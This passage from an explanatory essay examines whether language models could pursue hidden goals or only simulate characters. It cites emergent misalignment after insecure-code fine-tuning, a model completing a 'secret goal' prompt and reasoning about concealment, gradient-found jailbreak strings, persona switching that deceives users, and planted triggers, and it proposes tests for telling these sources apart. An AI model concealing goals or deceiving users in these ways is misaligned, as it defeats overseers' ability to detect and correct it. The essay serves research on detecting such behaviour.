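The argument also doesn't extend to models with further training. Developers often use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty doesn't reliably constrain the model when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. One apparent difficulty is that if the base model gives a continuation a probability of 1%, always choosing it produces a divergence of only 4.6 nats, however harmful the continuation is.

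### How an input could call up a character

Scherlis's post uses Azazel again in an example where someone writes a prompt with an editor's note. The note says that a friend, Joe, has correctly answered every question he was asked about "quantum sociobotany", and that his solution to a famous conjecture follows. The model infers that the most likely explanation for Joe's record is that he is secretly Azazel and has been answering questions to earn people's trust. It therefore outputs a document that looks like a solution but is a blueprint for a paperclip factory. The hidden goal in this example belongs to the supposed author and not to the network, which is predicting as well as it can.

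Whether this is a deviation from the trained objective depends on the evidence. Suppose one text in a million has a hostile author of this kind, and an odd phrase is 1,000 times more common in those texts than in others. After the phrase, the probability of a hostile author is about 0.1%. If the network overestimates the ratio as a million, an error of 6.9 nats, the probability rises to 50%, and the model will often write as a hostile author when it should almost never do so.

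Even if the original error serves no goal, its effects can be purposeful, because the training text is full of people with purposes and the error has led the model to simulate one of them. Over many inputs, the model's deviations would serve different goals, depending on which characters the errors happened to make it simulate.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous such a character could be. The 2023 post warned that a sufficiently large model might one day read a strange prompt as the work of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, and continue it with abilities nobody had seen before. Cohen and Hutter consider this implausible. A human author can describe a superintelligence taking over a fictional world without having a plan that would work in the real one, and a system that imitated the author would be no better informed. This is a strong argument about accurate imitation, but it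 is less reassuring about a model that combines the knowledge of many authors, or whose output goes straight to a computer that carries out commands.

### Evidence that models switch characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) argues that a base model learns to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

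In one example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to keep this hidden, and then gave an ordinary, helpful answer. They think it extremely unlikely that any training had rewarded this goal, which is familiar from stories about AI. The opening words made a secret goal the natural continuation, so the model had grounds for simulating a character with one, but those few words were enough to produce a goal and a plan for concealing it.

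Fine-tuning has produced broader changes. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then expressed desires, unrelated to programming, to harm humans or take over the world. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* similarly reports that a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states.

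Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would produce the training examples. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century. Training on the examples makes the Assistant more like that person in other ways too. The best evidence for this is that the broad change does not appear when the user explicitly asks for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but writing it on request does not suggest malice.

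Researchers studying emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o also found a feature inside the network that strongly controls it. Strengthening the feature increases the bad behaviour, and suppressing it makes the behaviour less common. The same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters, which suggests that the fine-tuning used a character type the model had already learned.

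Because fine-tuning changes the weights, neither result shows that an unusual input alone could have this effect. Other work that Marks and colleagues cite comes closer to showing this. It identified a direction in models' activations that corresponds to being the Assistant, and found that some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved a model away from it and made its behaviour less like the Assistant's. The direction already exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters.

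Adversarial strings may work differently. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used gradients to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think such a string exploits a "bug" in the network that simulates the Assistant, and doubt that the model treats it as evidence about the Assistant's character. Zou and colleagues searched for strings that make the reply begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here's", after which the most likely continuation is that the Assistant complies.

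On this account, the disturbance only has to last a few tokens. Everything after them is a reasonable prediction given how the reply began. The whole reply therefore serves the attacker's aim, even though the network's error was confined to the opening.

### Agency beyond the character

Marks and colleagues also ask whether anything in an assistant other than the character pursues goals. At one extreme, the "shoggoth" view holds that the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. The name comes from a tentacled monster in horror fiction, which AI researchers often draw behind a smiling mask. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

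They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which later training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would deceive the user even though neither character had lied.

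Models' behavior when they stop acting as the Assistant is some evidence against the shoggoth view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the request as part of a programming notebook file and continued the file. When other researchers asked an assistant to repeat one word many times, its output eventually came to resemble its original training text. In both cases the model did ordinary text prediction and showed no sign of a different agent.

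Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They wrote a message in which a user proposes to flip a coin to decide whether the model will solve a problem about dice (heads) or calculate how to poison a city's water supply (tails). The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers tried 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model prefers with each of five it avoids, and running each pair with the sides of the coin swapped. The model generally favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

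This is a directed deviation from good prediction, since the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on what follows it. Swapping the sides rules out a habit of writing "heads". The result also appears in the user's message, where the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues consider three explanations. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict that events go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other speakers. The experiment can't distinguish between these, but the base model's even split suggests that the preference came from later training rather than from learning to predict text.

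Marks and colleagues expect that much more of this later training would create opportunities for agency beyond the character, though they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew considerably. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* thought the question especially important and pointed to a scenario in which reinforcement learning uses more computing than the original training on text.

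### Telling the sources apart

Suppose a tester has found unusual inputs that make a model predict badly. A disturbed search for predictions, a simulated character and a hidden goal should respond differently to some further checks:

| Check | Disturbed search | Simulated character | Hidden goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put the input into texts by different speakers | No consistent aim | Aim changes with the speaker | Same aim throughout |
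| Change what the speaker stands to gain in the story | No consistent effect | Behaviour changes to suit | No change unless the goal is affected |
| Change what the model's real output can affect | No consistent effect | No change unless the character would know | Deviates more when it would help |
| See what knowledge the errors use | No pattern | What the character might know | Anything the network knows |

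Changing the speaker is probably the easiest way to tell a hidden goal from a simulated character. The tester could put the same odd string into a recipe, a court transcript and a villain's letter, and score how well the errors serve a possible aim, such as keeping the text going. A score of 0.3 in the villain's letter and zero in the other two would make a character the likelier source, while 0.3 in all three would point to a hidden goal. This is not conclusive, because a character's traits can also leak into text by other speakers, as the coin experiment shows. Running the same check on the base model would show whether later training is responsible.

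The third check works only if the real situation differs from the one in the story. For instance, the text might be a story set in a monastery in 1350, preceded by a note stating that a program will execute the output as commands. A monk has no use for a computer, so if the errors turned into working commands only when the note was present, the monk's goals could not explain them. But a base model gets information about its real situation only from its input, so it might treat the note as part of the story and start simulating someone who would use the computer.

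The tester can also delete the odd string and keep the first sentence the model wrote after it. If that sentence has established a character, the model should stay in character without the string, just as a compliant opening is often enough to make an assistant comply. A hidden goal that needs the string to stay active should stop affecting the output. A goal that needs the string only to activate it might continue if something in the sentence could keep it active, as the keyword in the 2023 example was meant to do.

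Looking inside the network could help with ambiguous cases. If the errors disappear when the tester suppresses features that are also active for fictional villains, they probably depend on a character. But a hidden goal might rely on the same features the network uses to simulate people, and then suppressing them would stop those errors too. Finding no such feature would be weak evidence of a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from the original training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be missing features that don't resemble a character.

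All these checks need an input that causes the deviation. A goal that affects the output once in 10¹² tokens has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a billion tokens of ordinary testing. Searching directly for the trigger could be just as hard if the trigger were as precise as those Souly and colleagues planted, because the model's behaviour would look normal after a near miss.
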